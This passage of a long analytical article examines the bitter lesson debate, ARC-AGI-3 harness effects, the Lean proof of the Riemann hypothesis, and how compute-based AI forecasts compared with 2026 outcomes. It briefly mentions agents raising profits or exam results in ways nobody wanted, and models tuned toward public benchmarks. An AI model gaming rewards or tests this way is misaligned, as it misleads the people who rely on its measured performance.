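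OpenAI had raised the issue in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the standard harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and eventually dropped the oldest moves too, so the model had to work out each game again at every turn. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old material raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

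ARC Prize answered that a standard setup keeps comparisons between companies fair, The Decoder reported. It also thinks that a future AGI should manage under the standard conditions. Its position has some basis, because *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, had listed memory among the abilities the games would require, and a harness that manages memory for the model does part of the test. But taking away a model's plan after every move is an odd way to measure how well it learns. The Next Web's sceptical headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far, since no harness had brought an earlier OpenAI model near 99.9%.

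Astra's scores suggest that memory was the main obstacle. In the standard setup, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. In the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7%, even with no extra reasoning. Astra could evidently work out the games but often forgot what it had worked out.

People therefore contributed a great deal to the result, as Brooks would have expected. But unlike Deep Blue's chess features, the memory system they contributed contains no information about any of the games and works equally well for writing software. More elaborate engineering does not always help. ARC Prize noted that one of three prize-winning entries in an ARC-AGI-3 contest for outside developers got its best score with all its extra components switched off.

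GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled without any more training compute, which complicates forecasting. Strands Agents reports that Claude Opus 5's score went from 30.16% to 99.95% with its own harness. A forecaster who had used the standard scores to estimate how much training compute such games require would have overestimated it.

### Symbols that the model writes

Marcus and his critics both found support in the way Astra plays. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes describe each game in a compact code that it invented. One note gives the turn number, the player's coordinates, what the player is carrying and which way it faces. Others list the lengths of moving parts and the exact order in which to change them.

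Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic models of the world, having campaigned for such models for nearly a decade. But he wrote that the key question was how robust the ability is, and that too little was known about how Astra works inside. He expected Astra to perform best in fields where a computer can check the answer, and to have many problems with open-ended tasks.

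Marcus can fairly claim to be partly right, because a system that had learned nothing like variables and rules would struggle to write notes of this kind and then act on them. But he wanted engineers to build a hybrid, and here the network learned to produce the notation itself. The notation also may not be essential. Astra did much better when it could also keep its private reasoning, which outsiders cannot see, so the visible notes cannot account for all of its ability. We would learn more about whether the notation is essential by forbidding it and measuring the drop in performance than by collecting any number of examples of it.

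Code execution goes further. A language model may make a mistake when it multiplies two long numbers itself, but it can write a line of Python and have the computer multiply them exactly. In another harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could run programs it had written. For a maze game with guards and patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go, then checked the predictions against what happened. ARC Prize warns that such results reflect the model and its tools together, and the human testers had no such tools. Astra also reached 99.9% in the adapted setup, which adds memory but no code interpreter, so it did not need to run code to do well at these games.

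Hand-built symbolic systems still do well where compute is scarce. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network that searches for short rules to explain each puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.000035 each. AlexNot and NVARC, the neural network that had won the 2025 contest with 24%, together scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

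*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC solvers, goes further and treats explicit composition, or building complex rules from simpler parts, as necessary for high performance. A comparison of existing systems can show that composition helped the best of them, but not that every high-performing system needs it. The AlexNot paper does not advocate a return to purely symbolic AI. Its results look like the early part of Sutton's pattern, since general models with far larger budgets now score above 95%.

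### Proof checkers

Symbolic tools matter most in mathematics. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results. This is symbol manipulation in exactly Marcus's sense, but the kernel does not suggest which step to try next.

DeepMind's AlphaProof used a neural network to propose proof steps in Lean, whose kernel accepted or rejected them. DeepMind trained the network on the successful proofs, using a method based on AlphaZero's. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after people had translated them into Lean. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth using a deduction engine with human-written geometry rules. Together they reached silver-medal standard. A year later, general language models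 from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard by writing proofs in ordinary language without a formal checker, so neither the geometry rules nor Lean was necessary at that level.

The largest case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026 after working on it with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof checkers.

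Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it shows what AI can do alone. Alpöge guided the work for months. He and Claude also relied on Lean and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics built over years by hundreds of people or more. Marcus argued that nothing comparable exists for medicine, business or robotics. He likened the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which used special-purpose brute force that did not carry over to much else.

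His point about guidance holds for this proof, but AI does not always need so much guidance. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that Quanta Magazine contrasted the proof with OpenAI's October release of 377 mathematical results, most of which came from a single prompt.

The comparison with Deep Blue fits Lean and mathlib better than it fits Claude. Claude, unlike Deep Blue's chips, is a general model that also writes letters and software. Lean and mathlib are specialised, as Marcus says, but the proof is about eight times as long as mathlib, so most of the formal mathematics in it was new. Marcus also criticised the proof for being 250,000 pages long, a figure that Alpöge later admitted was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at 60,000 pages, which is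 still far too long for anyone to read.

### Who wrote in the knowledge?

People can agree on the facts about these systems and still disagree about what those facts show. In Marcus's view, the companies that bet on scaling have ended up with hybrids, because exact reasoning needs symbols, and Lean and Python provide them. A follower of Sutton would answer that the models have learned to use general tools, much as mathematicians use paper, and that using such tools is not evidence against the learning approach.

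One way to tell these apart is to ask whether each symbolic part contains domain knowledge that people wrote into it, or only runs or checks the model's output. With an interpreter or a checker, the model still has to find the solutions, and it can get better at this as compute grows.

| System | Symbolic part | What people wrote in about the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2020 ARC contest | Search through combinations of grid operations | The operations |
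| AlphaGeometry 2 | Deduction engine | The rules of geometry |
| AlphaProof | Lean | The mathematics in mathlib, and the translated contest problems |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Lean | The mathematics in mathlib, and Alpöge's guidance |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | Its own notation | Nothing about the games |
| GPT-6 Astra, PRO-LONG | Programs it wrote for each game | Nothing about the games |

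By this criterion, the first two systems support Marcus and the last two support Sutton. The two that use Lean fall in between, because the kernel only checks proofs but mathlib is human knowledge in symbolic form. Researchers could test how much the library matters by giving a model only the kernel and the basic axioms, having it build the rest, and seeing whether more compute closes the gap with systems that have mathlib. Much of mathlib restates mathematics that is also in textbooks, which are in a model's training data anyway, so the library may save a lot of work without supplying many of the ideas.

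Checkers can also take a lot of work to build. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if the underlying model knows enough about it and something can tell exactly whether an answer is correct. Marcus makes much the same argument, and says he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. One small kernel can check proofs in all of mathematics, but no comparable program can tell whether a diagnosis was careful or a business plan wise. If people have to build a separate checker for every profession, then when AI transforms the economy depends on how fast they can build them as well as on compute.

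Cotra's long-horizon hypothesis already allows for slow feedback, but not for tasks where nobody can say exactly what a right answer is. Marcus has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on ten tasks they chose at the end of 2024. In September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

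## Do large language models follow the lesson?

Marcus and Sutton both doubt that large language models lead to general intelligence. Marcus thinks the models lack something that engineers should build in, while Sutton thinks people have already put too much of their own knowledge into them. Many AI researchers regard these models as the best confirmation of Sutton's essay. Much of the disagreement is about whether human-written text counts as human knowledge in Sutton's sense.

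### Why they look like confirmation

Developers begin with pretraining, which uses one general architecture and one task. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is already in it, so Brooks's complaint about the work of labelling pictures doesn't apply at this stage.

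Language was also a field that seemed especially to need hand-written structure. The economics website Econlib points out that earlier language programs emphasised linguistic rules, while GPT-3 and its successors combined a generic architecture with vast amounts of data and compute. Sutton agrees with this much, and in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* he called language models an "amazing scientific breakthrough" in an area that had always been a holdout for symbolic methods.

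Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that people who build leading models routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it benefits from added compute without further effort. They take for granted that language models meet this standard, because scaling laws show the loss falling as compute grows.

### Sutton's dissent

When Patel raised this view in their September 2025 interview, Sutton said that whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson was "an interesting question". He said they improve with massive computation "up to the limits of the Internet", but also build in a lot of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from experience to surpass them, which would make language models the next knowledge-based method to be overtaken. In the Sequoia Capital podcast, he described them as both a positive and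 a negative example, because they allowed enormous scaling at first but rely on the internet, which is finite and much smaller than the world.

Sutton's deeper objection is that a language model learns to predict what a person would say. He thinks a model of the world should predict what will happen after an action, so that the learner can check the prediction against the result. He told Patel that a language model lacks "ground truth" because nothing in its training defines the right thing to say. He also thinks it has no goal, since predicting the next token doesn't change anything in the world.

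The contrast is less sharp than Sutton makes it. To predict the next line of a chemist's notebook, a model has to predict the result of an experiment, so text carries information about what happens. But the model can't choose the experiments, and it learns only about those that someone wrote down. Patel also argued that a model trained on olympiad problems has the goal of solving them. Sutton accepted this for mathematics, where a program can work out the consequences of its assumptions, but said that an agent in the physical world has to learn what its actions lead to.

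Sutton also objects that language models stop learning once developers release them, because conversations do not change their weights. A new employee becomes useful by learning the habits of particular clients and colleagues, which nobody could have put into a training set in advance. Sutton and Khurram Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, call the idea behind this objection the big world hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the world is so much more complex than any agent that every agent must rely on rough approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it meets.

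Language models do adapt within a conversation. In *Andrej Karpathy*, another 2025 interview, Patel compared how much a model stores from its training with how much it stores from the current conversation. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token of training text, but about 320 kilobytes for each token of the conversation, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy likened the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago and the conversation to working memory.

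GPT-6 Astra succeeded at the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games by using its working memory to learn from the results of its own moves. This is evidence against Sutton's earlier claim to Patel that language models don't change in response to what happens, but only within a single task. It doesn't show that a model could accumulate a year of experience in a job this way.

Sutton uses animal learning as his standard. Infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them how, he said, and squirrels don't go to school. Patel answered with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of seal hunting in the Arctic, which involves too many steps for anyone to reason out alone, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton accepted this but called such imitation a small thing on top of trial and error. Forecasters care a great deal about what people learn from one another, because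 it includes science and engineering.

### The era of experience

Earlier that year, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) had called for AI that learns from its own experience instead. In their history of AI, programs such as AlphaZero, a successor to the AlphaGo project that David Silver led at DeepMind, first learned by trial and error inside games. Developers then turned to human data, which made AI much broader but took away its ability to discover things for itself. Silver and Sutton argue that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could improve a strong model, and that this data does not contain new theorems and technologies.

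In "Welcome to the Era of Experience," David Silver and Richard Sutton call for agents to generate their own data by acting, so that the data improves as the agents do. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

The kind of agent they propose would have one long stream of experience instead of separate conversations, and could pursue a goal for months or years. It would use sensors and laboratory equipment as well as text, and plan by predicting the effects of its actions. Its rewards would come from measured consequences rather than an expert's opinion of a plan. For example, if an expert judges cake recipes only by reading them, the agent can never discover that a recipe the expert dislikes makes a better cake. To learn that, it needs someone to bake the cake and report how it tastes.

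People want different things from an agent, so Silver and Sutton suggest that a separate network could choose the reward to suit the user. If someone asks to get fitter, the network might base the reward on heart rate, sleep and step counts, and adjust the mix according to how satisfied the user is. The agent would then do most of its learning independently, guided by a small amount of human feedback.

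The difficult part is measuring whether an agent's actions helped. Silver and Sutton list dozens of possible signals, including profit, exam results and carbon dioxide levels. But an agent can raise profits or exam results in ways nobody wanted, and the level of carbon dioxide in the air is almost useless for judging one agent's actions. They accept that rewards may need correcting over time and may still be imperfect. They also acknowledge that physical experience is slow, since a new drug needs trials however well an AI designs it. They think this slowness may naturally slow AI's improvement of itself.

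In this paper, Silver and Sutton wrote that today's technology, with the right algorithms, was already a powerful enough foundation, and they treated the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as an early sign of the change. But a few months later, Sutton told Patel that language models were the wrong place to start. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, whose first funding round reportedly raised about a billion dollars, according to *Era of Experience* (2026).

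### Karpathy's reply

Karpathy accepted much of Sutton's criticism. People wrote the text that language models learn from, selected the examples for later training and chose the mix of reinforcement learning tasks. Nobody has a single algorithm that could learn everything from experience in the world.

Karpathy wasn't sure that such an algorithm exists. AlphaZero learned Go from nothing, but Go is a simple, closed world, and animals don't learn that way. A zebra can run within a few dozen minutes of its birth, so evolution must have built in most of what it needs. It couldn't learn to run that quickly by twitching its muscles at random until something earned a reward. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they start from pretraining instead, which Karpathy called "our crappy evolution".

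At OpenAI he had worked on an agent that was supposed to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse, without starting from a language model. He told Patel that the project came far too early, because an agent that presses keys at random finds too few rewards to learn from. Developers now train such agents on top of language models.

Reading how people do a task can greatly reduce the trial and error an agent needs to learn it. Suppose the task requires ten correct actions in a row, each chosen from 20 options. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in ten trillion attempts. An agent that has read about such tasks, and so picks correctly half the time, succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, which is often enough to learn from its successes.

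Patel objected that evolution mainly gives animals a way of learning, rather than knowledge, since three gigabytes of DNA cannot specify every connection in a brain. Karpathy replied that during pretraining a network picks up facts but also develops general procedures for solving problems, which he calls a "cognitive core". He suspected that the facts hold models back by leading them to rely on memory, and he wanted researchers to find ways to remove some of those facts.

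Karpathy's position is close to Sutton's view that human knowledge eventually gets in the way. But Karpathy would use the knowledge first and remove it later, while Sutton would rather not start with it. The history of Go partly supports both of them. Human games helped DeepMind build AlphaGo, and a year later AlphaGo Zero, trained without them, played better. Whether anyone can do the same outside games, where problems are messier, is still an open question.

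### What reasoning models learn for themselves

Since late 2024, developers have trained reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, described the basic procedure to Patel in *Ilya Sutskever*. The model gets a problem and may take many thousands of steps before it gives a solution. It learns nothing from the attempt until then, when a grader scores the solution and training uses the score to reinforce or discourage every step that led to it.

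Sutskever expected developers to add a value function, which estimates how well an attempt is going before it ends. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows something went wrong without finishing the game. Sutton described the same solution to Patel for goals that take years, such as building a company. Each sign of progress raises the estimated chance of success, and that increase serves as a reward for the action that led to it.

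This training has the goal and the right answers that Sutton found missing from pretraining, and the model learns by trial and error. But people still supply much of what goes into the training.

| Ingredient | Main source | Does more compute supply more of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Text that people wrote | Until the useful text runs out |
| Attempts at each problem | The model | Yes |
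| Grades | Answer keys, test programs and proof checkers | Yes, once someone has built the grader |
| Problems | People, and programs that vary existing problems | Partly |
| Choice of what to practise | Teams at each company | Not directly |

Sutskever had heard that every company has teams that just produce new training environments. He thought these teams often took their ideas, perhaps inadvertently, from the public tests their company wanted to do well on. He compared the resulting models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and thought a classmate who does well after only 100 hours would probably have the better career. In his view, this kind of training helped explain why models did so much better on tests than in ordinary work.

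Reinforcement learning also changes how much a model learns from a unit of compute. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, even for a 10,000-token attempt, whereas in pretraining every token provides a correction. Sutskever said that by late 2025 companies were reportedly using more compute on reinforcement learning than on pretraining, but got relatively little learning from each attempt. A forecaster who adds the two amounts together treats very different uses of compute as equivalent.

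### Is data a form of human knowledge?

In 2019, Sutton mainly criticised researchers for building their own theories of how to play chess or recognise speech into their systems. Nobody wrote a theory of grammar into GPT-3, so by that standard language models follow the lesson. In 2025 he applied a stricter standard, under which learning from human examples also counts as relying on human knowledge.

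If Sutton applied the stricter standard to his original essay, he would lose half of his evidence, because hidden Markov models learned from recordings of people speaking and vision networks learned from pictures that people had labelled. He could reply that the recordings are samples of what a speech recogniser has to deal with, while a language model uses text as a substitute for the world. This reply works for speech but not for picture labels, which record people's judgements.

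A more useful test is whether human effort has to grow along with compute. Ordinary web text does well for a while, because people had already written it. Solutions that a company commissions from experts do badly, as picture labels do. A training environment falls in between, because people have to build it but a model can then practise in it as often as compute allows. Language models therefore followed the lesson closely while unused text was plentiful, and they follow it less closely the more their developers rely on commissioned data.

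Sonya Huang of the investment firm Sequoia suggested that synthetic data, which models or other programs generate, might remove the limit. Sutton called this "just a big mistake". Javed asked who would generate the data if the engineers at all the leading companies went on vacation. He said a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat, would need specialists to work out the right data first. Huang pointed out that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers had to build those simulators and correct them whenever they failed to match the real world. He would rather have the agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience.

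This objection is weak when the simulator is simple and exact, as it is for Go or for proofs in Lean. Sutton grants that in games and mathematics a program can already compute the consequences of each move. By late 2026, some of the most impressive results in AI fell under this exception.

### Sutskever and LeCun

Sutskever's main complaint is that models generalise far worse than people. A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but wouldn't make some of the mistakes models make. He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and told Patel in November 2025 that the field was returning to research, "just with big computers". He said that pretraining data would run out and that he did not believe a hundred times the scale would transform everything. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that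 scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing.

The progress of 2026 doesn't refute this, because Sutskever expected progress to continue. The rapid fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss suggests that pretraining could still yield larger gains than his remarks implied. But if the fall came from two years of accumulated research, as gw argued, it also fits Sutskever's description of an age of research with big computers.

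Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks in the late 1980s, thinks text is the wrong thing for AI to learn from. He left Meta after 12 years to build "world models" at a new company, AMI Labs, with a reported $1 billion in seed funding. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July he called language models useful but said they would not lead to real intelligence. He argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online.

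LeCun gave his reasons again in Seoul in October, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He said that predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics, but that most information about the real world is much harder to predict. He added that teenagers can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself under all conditions. He wants systems that learn physical laws and causes, and use them to predict the results of actions.

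The comparison with teenagers is not quite a fair measure of learning speed, because teenagers have watched the world for many years before they first drive. LeCun would say that language models lack this experience. But AI could transform the economy by automating research done on computers before it can drive everywhere. So even if he is right about the physical world, the forecasts of transformative AI may not be much too early.

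Neither LeCun nor Sutskever wants to return to hand-written rules. Like Sutton, they are looking for better ways to learn.

### What this means for forecasts

A forecaster can therefore accept the bitter lesson and still deny that the compute used on today's methods shows how close advanced AI is. A better method could probably run in many of the same data centres, but Cotra's estimate of the compute needed would be for the wrong kind of system, as Yudkowsky argued.

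Sutton and Javed's plans show how different the compute requirement might be. They hope to build a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts. Javed admits this is impossible with current hardware. Sutton reasons that ten years of Moore's law would bring a hundredfold improvement, so the plan works only if the same mind could run today on 2,000 watts, about as much as an electric kettle uses. If he is right, the missing algorithm is a much bigger obstacle than the supply of compute. But he says they have only "a vision and inklings" of how to get there.

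Doubts about current methods lower a forecast, but compute trends cannot determine by how much. As a hypothetical example, suppose a forecaster thinks transformative AI has an 80% chance of arriving within ten years if current methods are good enough. If they aren't, researchers have a 5% chance each year of producing it some other way, or about 40% over the decade. Someone who is 60% confident in current methods should put the overall chance at 64%, and someone only 20% confident should put it at 48%. Any forecaster who shares Sutton's doubts therefore needs some estimate of how often new methods appear. Karpathy, for instance, told Patel in October 2025 that agents able to work like employees were about a decade away. He based this on his experience of the field and of other people's predictions, not on a calculation of compute.

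Experience in the physical world also adds delays that more chips can't remove. If each experiment takes a month and depends on the result of the last, ten experiments take ten months. A developer can run many experiments at once, but that requires laboratories or robots as well as compute.

In a follow-up on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel said he expected language models to reach general intelligence first and then build successors based on Sutton's vision. Current methods would then matter even if Sutton is right about what should replace them. For many forecasts, language models would only have to become good enough at AI research to find the missing method. The compute needed to reach that point would then matter more than the compute needed for them to become generally intelligent themselves.

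## How have compute-centric forecasts fared?

As of December 2026 nobody has built transformative AI, so it is too early to score the dates that Cotra and Davidson gave. But several years of data now show how fast the inputs to their models grew. John Crox used such data in a 2025 report card on Davidson's model, and in February 2026 Scott Alexander drew on the report card to review Bio Anchors on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Both found that effective compute had grown far faster than the forecasters expected. Alexander mostly blames the estimate of algorithmic progress. Crox's calculations suggest that the estimate of how much compute AGI requires mattered at least as much.

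### Growth forecast and growth observed

Both reviewers took their observed growth rates from Epoch AI. The table compares those rates with Cotra's for the years after 2025 and with the original settings of Davidson's model.

| Yearly growth | Cotra, after 2025 | Davidson's original settings | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.4-fold | 1.9-fold | About 2.5-fold |
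| Compute per dollar | 1.3-fold | Slow growth | 1.35- to 1.6-fold |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Left out | Rising |
| Algorithms | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 2.4-fold | 2.5-fold | 10.7- to 12-fold |

Alexander thinks both forecasters came close on spending and on the price of compute. His judgment is fair for the amount spent. Cotra assumed the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, with $300 million as a conservative figure, and Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million. The growth rates match less well, but Cotra's slower rate starts only in 2025, so growth in the early 2020s is not a direct test of it.

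Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, which looks too high. Crox puts the original growth rate in Davidson's model at about 2.5-fold, and Cotra's three rates multiply to 2.4. The higher figure may include the steep rise in spending that Cotra expected before 2025. Alexander also gives 3.6-fold as the actual annual growth in physical compute. That fits his total for effective compute, because 3.6 times the threefold gain from algorithms is about 10.7. If 2.5 is the right forecast figure, the annual growth factor for effective compute was more than four times the forecast, not three times.

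This also changes the share of the error that came from algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7, but only about half of the gap between Crox's figures of 2.5 and 12. Physical compute accounts for the rest in each case.

Cotra based her rate for algorithms mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She then slowed the rate, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on a transformative task that nobody can yet measure. Alexander reports that later research suggested faster progress on harder tasks, which left more room for improvement, because researchers had already made the easy improvements on matching AlexNet. Cotra's adjustment explains less than a third of her underestimate, since even halving every 16 months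 means only 1.7-fold progress a year, far below threefold.

Some of what the reviewers call algorithmic progress came from better data. Epoch AI attributes the threefold yearly saving to both new training techniques and data improvements.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament predicted algorithmic progress more accurately than Cotra did, but spending on training less accurately. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, they expected the compute needed for a fixed result to halve every 1.6 years, while she expected it to take two to three and a half years. But they expected the largest training run to cost only $35 million by the end of 2024, and developers had passed that by 2023. Their inputs gave a later median date for transformative AI than hers, which now looks like a move in the wrong direction.

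The structure of Cotra's forecast held up well enough for Alexander to call it prescient, yet her median now looks decades late. Her largest single error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress, which the bitter lesson encourages people to neglect and which was the component she had spent the least time on. Errors in the yearly rate of algorithmic progress compound. Over ten years, threefold yearly progress yields more than 4,000 times as much improvement as 1.3-fold progress does. The bitter lesson makes this easy to overlook, because if compute decides the outcome in the long run, algorithms look like a small correction to make at the end.

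Nostalgebraist, an early critic of Cotra's model, warned that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses, but mentioned algorithms only in passing. Another early critic, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that she had entered the halving times as single values instead of ranges, which made the result overconfident. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

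### The growth rate or the requirement?

Crox raised the growth rates in Davidson's model and also cut the compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³². Alexander writes that the model gives AGI in 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, which wrongly suggests that faster growth explains the whole difference.

| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
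| Original settings | About 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The 2030 figure is the mean of Crox's forecast, which also allows for slower growth in spending. His conservative scenario ends in 2035. His aggressive scenario, in which AI can do every task by the end of 2026, is almost certainly wrong.

The lower requirement is based on a judgement about AI systems rather than on the brain. Crox guessed that the best models of late 2024 could automate 1% to 10% of the tasks in AI research, with a central figure of 2.5%, though he thought the true share might be as low as 0.25% or as high as 15%. He estimated those models' effective compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP, then used Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude more. He called the change in growth rates uncontroversial and the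 lower requirement more debatable.

Critics of Alexander's review argue that the compute requirement was always the hard part to estimate, and that Cotra got it badly wrong. Kokotajlo, for example, praised her framework but replaced her anchors with his own estimate of the compute needed. Crox's results support these critics, since changing the requirement alone moved the forecast date by eight years, compared with five or six for changing the growth rates alone.

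The critics also object to how Cotra reached her number. Multiplying five guesses that are each wrong by about a factor of two usually gives an answer within a factor of five, because the errors partly cancel, but this works only if every guess is roughly right. The critics see no connection between the computation in nematode brains and the computation needed to train an AI, so they do not think that including nematode brains as one hypothesis among several adds information. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors cancel, and that keeping only the human brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the result. That shows the extreme anchors did little harm, but it is not a reason to trust the middle one.

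In Cotra's defence, nobody in 2020 could have estimated the requirement as Crox did, because no model then automated a measurable share of research. Crox set the requirement by judging how capable recent models were. Current opinion about AGI reflects the same judgement, so the corrected model's agreement with that opinion is less impressive.

Alexander goes too far when he says that METR's measurements have ruled out Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis. METR measures how long a task takes a person, whereas Cotra's horizon concerns feedback during training. A model trained on short tasks can learn to do long ones. Also, no one has yet used the compute this hypothesis requires. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year after Crox's estimate for 2024, the largest models of late 2026 are trained with the equivalent of about 10³⁰ FLOP using 2020 algorithms, a tenth of the short-horizon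 median.

Yudkowsky argues in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that a poorly founded median forecast of 30 years controlled how Open Philanthropy spent its money. A commenter whose research group Open Philanthropy had funded agreed that 30 years was a fair summary of its view around 2020, but thought this had made little difference to technical grants, because people mostly act on the chance that AI comes early. The commenter considered compute-based forecasting a bad method but better than any other that people have tried. They thought the original dates were too late mainly because Cotra had left out how AI would speed up its own development, which Davidson later added. That cannot be the main reason, because effective compute was already growing several times faster than forecast before AI contributed much to research.

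### Forecasts made on other grounds

Compute-based forecasters underestimated AI progress, and so did other groups. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

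| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
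| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the first two questions were higher than most but still far too low. In March 2025 he had predicted that pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computation at the time of answering, and better software around the model would all keep producing progress through 2028, and so far they have. His numbers were too low largely because he did not know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and he often guessed halfway between it and the older one. Cautious forecasts about the wider economy were right, since AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment.

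One of the most accurate forecasts was *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that Kokotajlo helped write. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. *AI 2027* put the leading company's revenue in September 2026 at $38 billion a year, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Extrapolating trends in ability also produced good forecasts without any estimate of compute. METR (2026) found that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so that trend implied roughly seven hours by November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

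Cotra, who now works at METR, extrapolated this trend in January 2026 and predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called this forecast much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and she guessed that the figure would exceed 100. The 27 hours measured in November is much closer to her first forecast, but METR had changed the tasks by then, so the result does not show which forecast was better.

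The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

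A long horizon on METR's tasks may also be weak evidence of how AI performs on ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's results with the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and the horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times too long for both. A scenario can therefore be nearly right about revenue but far off about how much research a model can do unaided, which is what a forecaster of transformative AI needs to know.

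### Inputs that rose together

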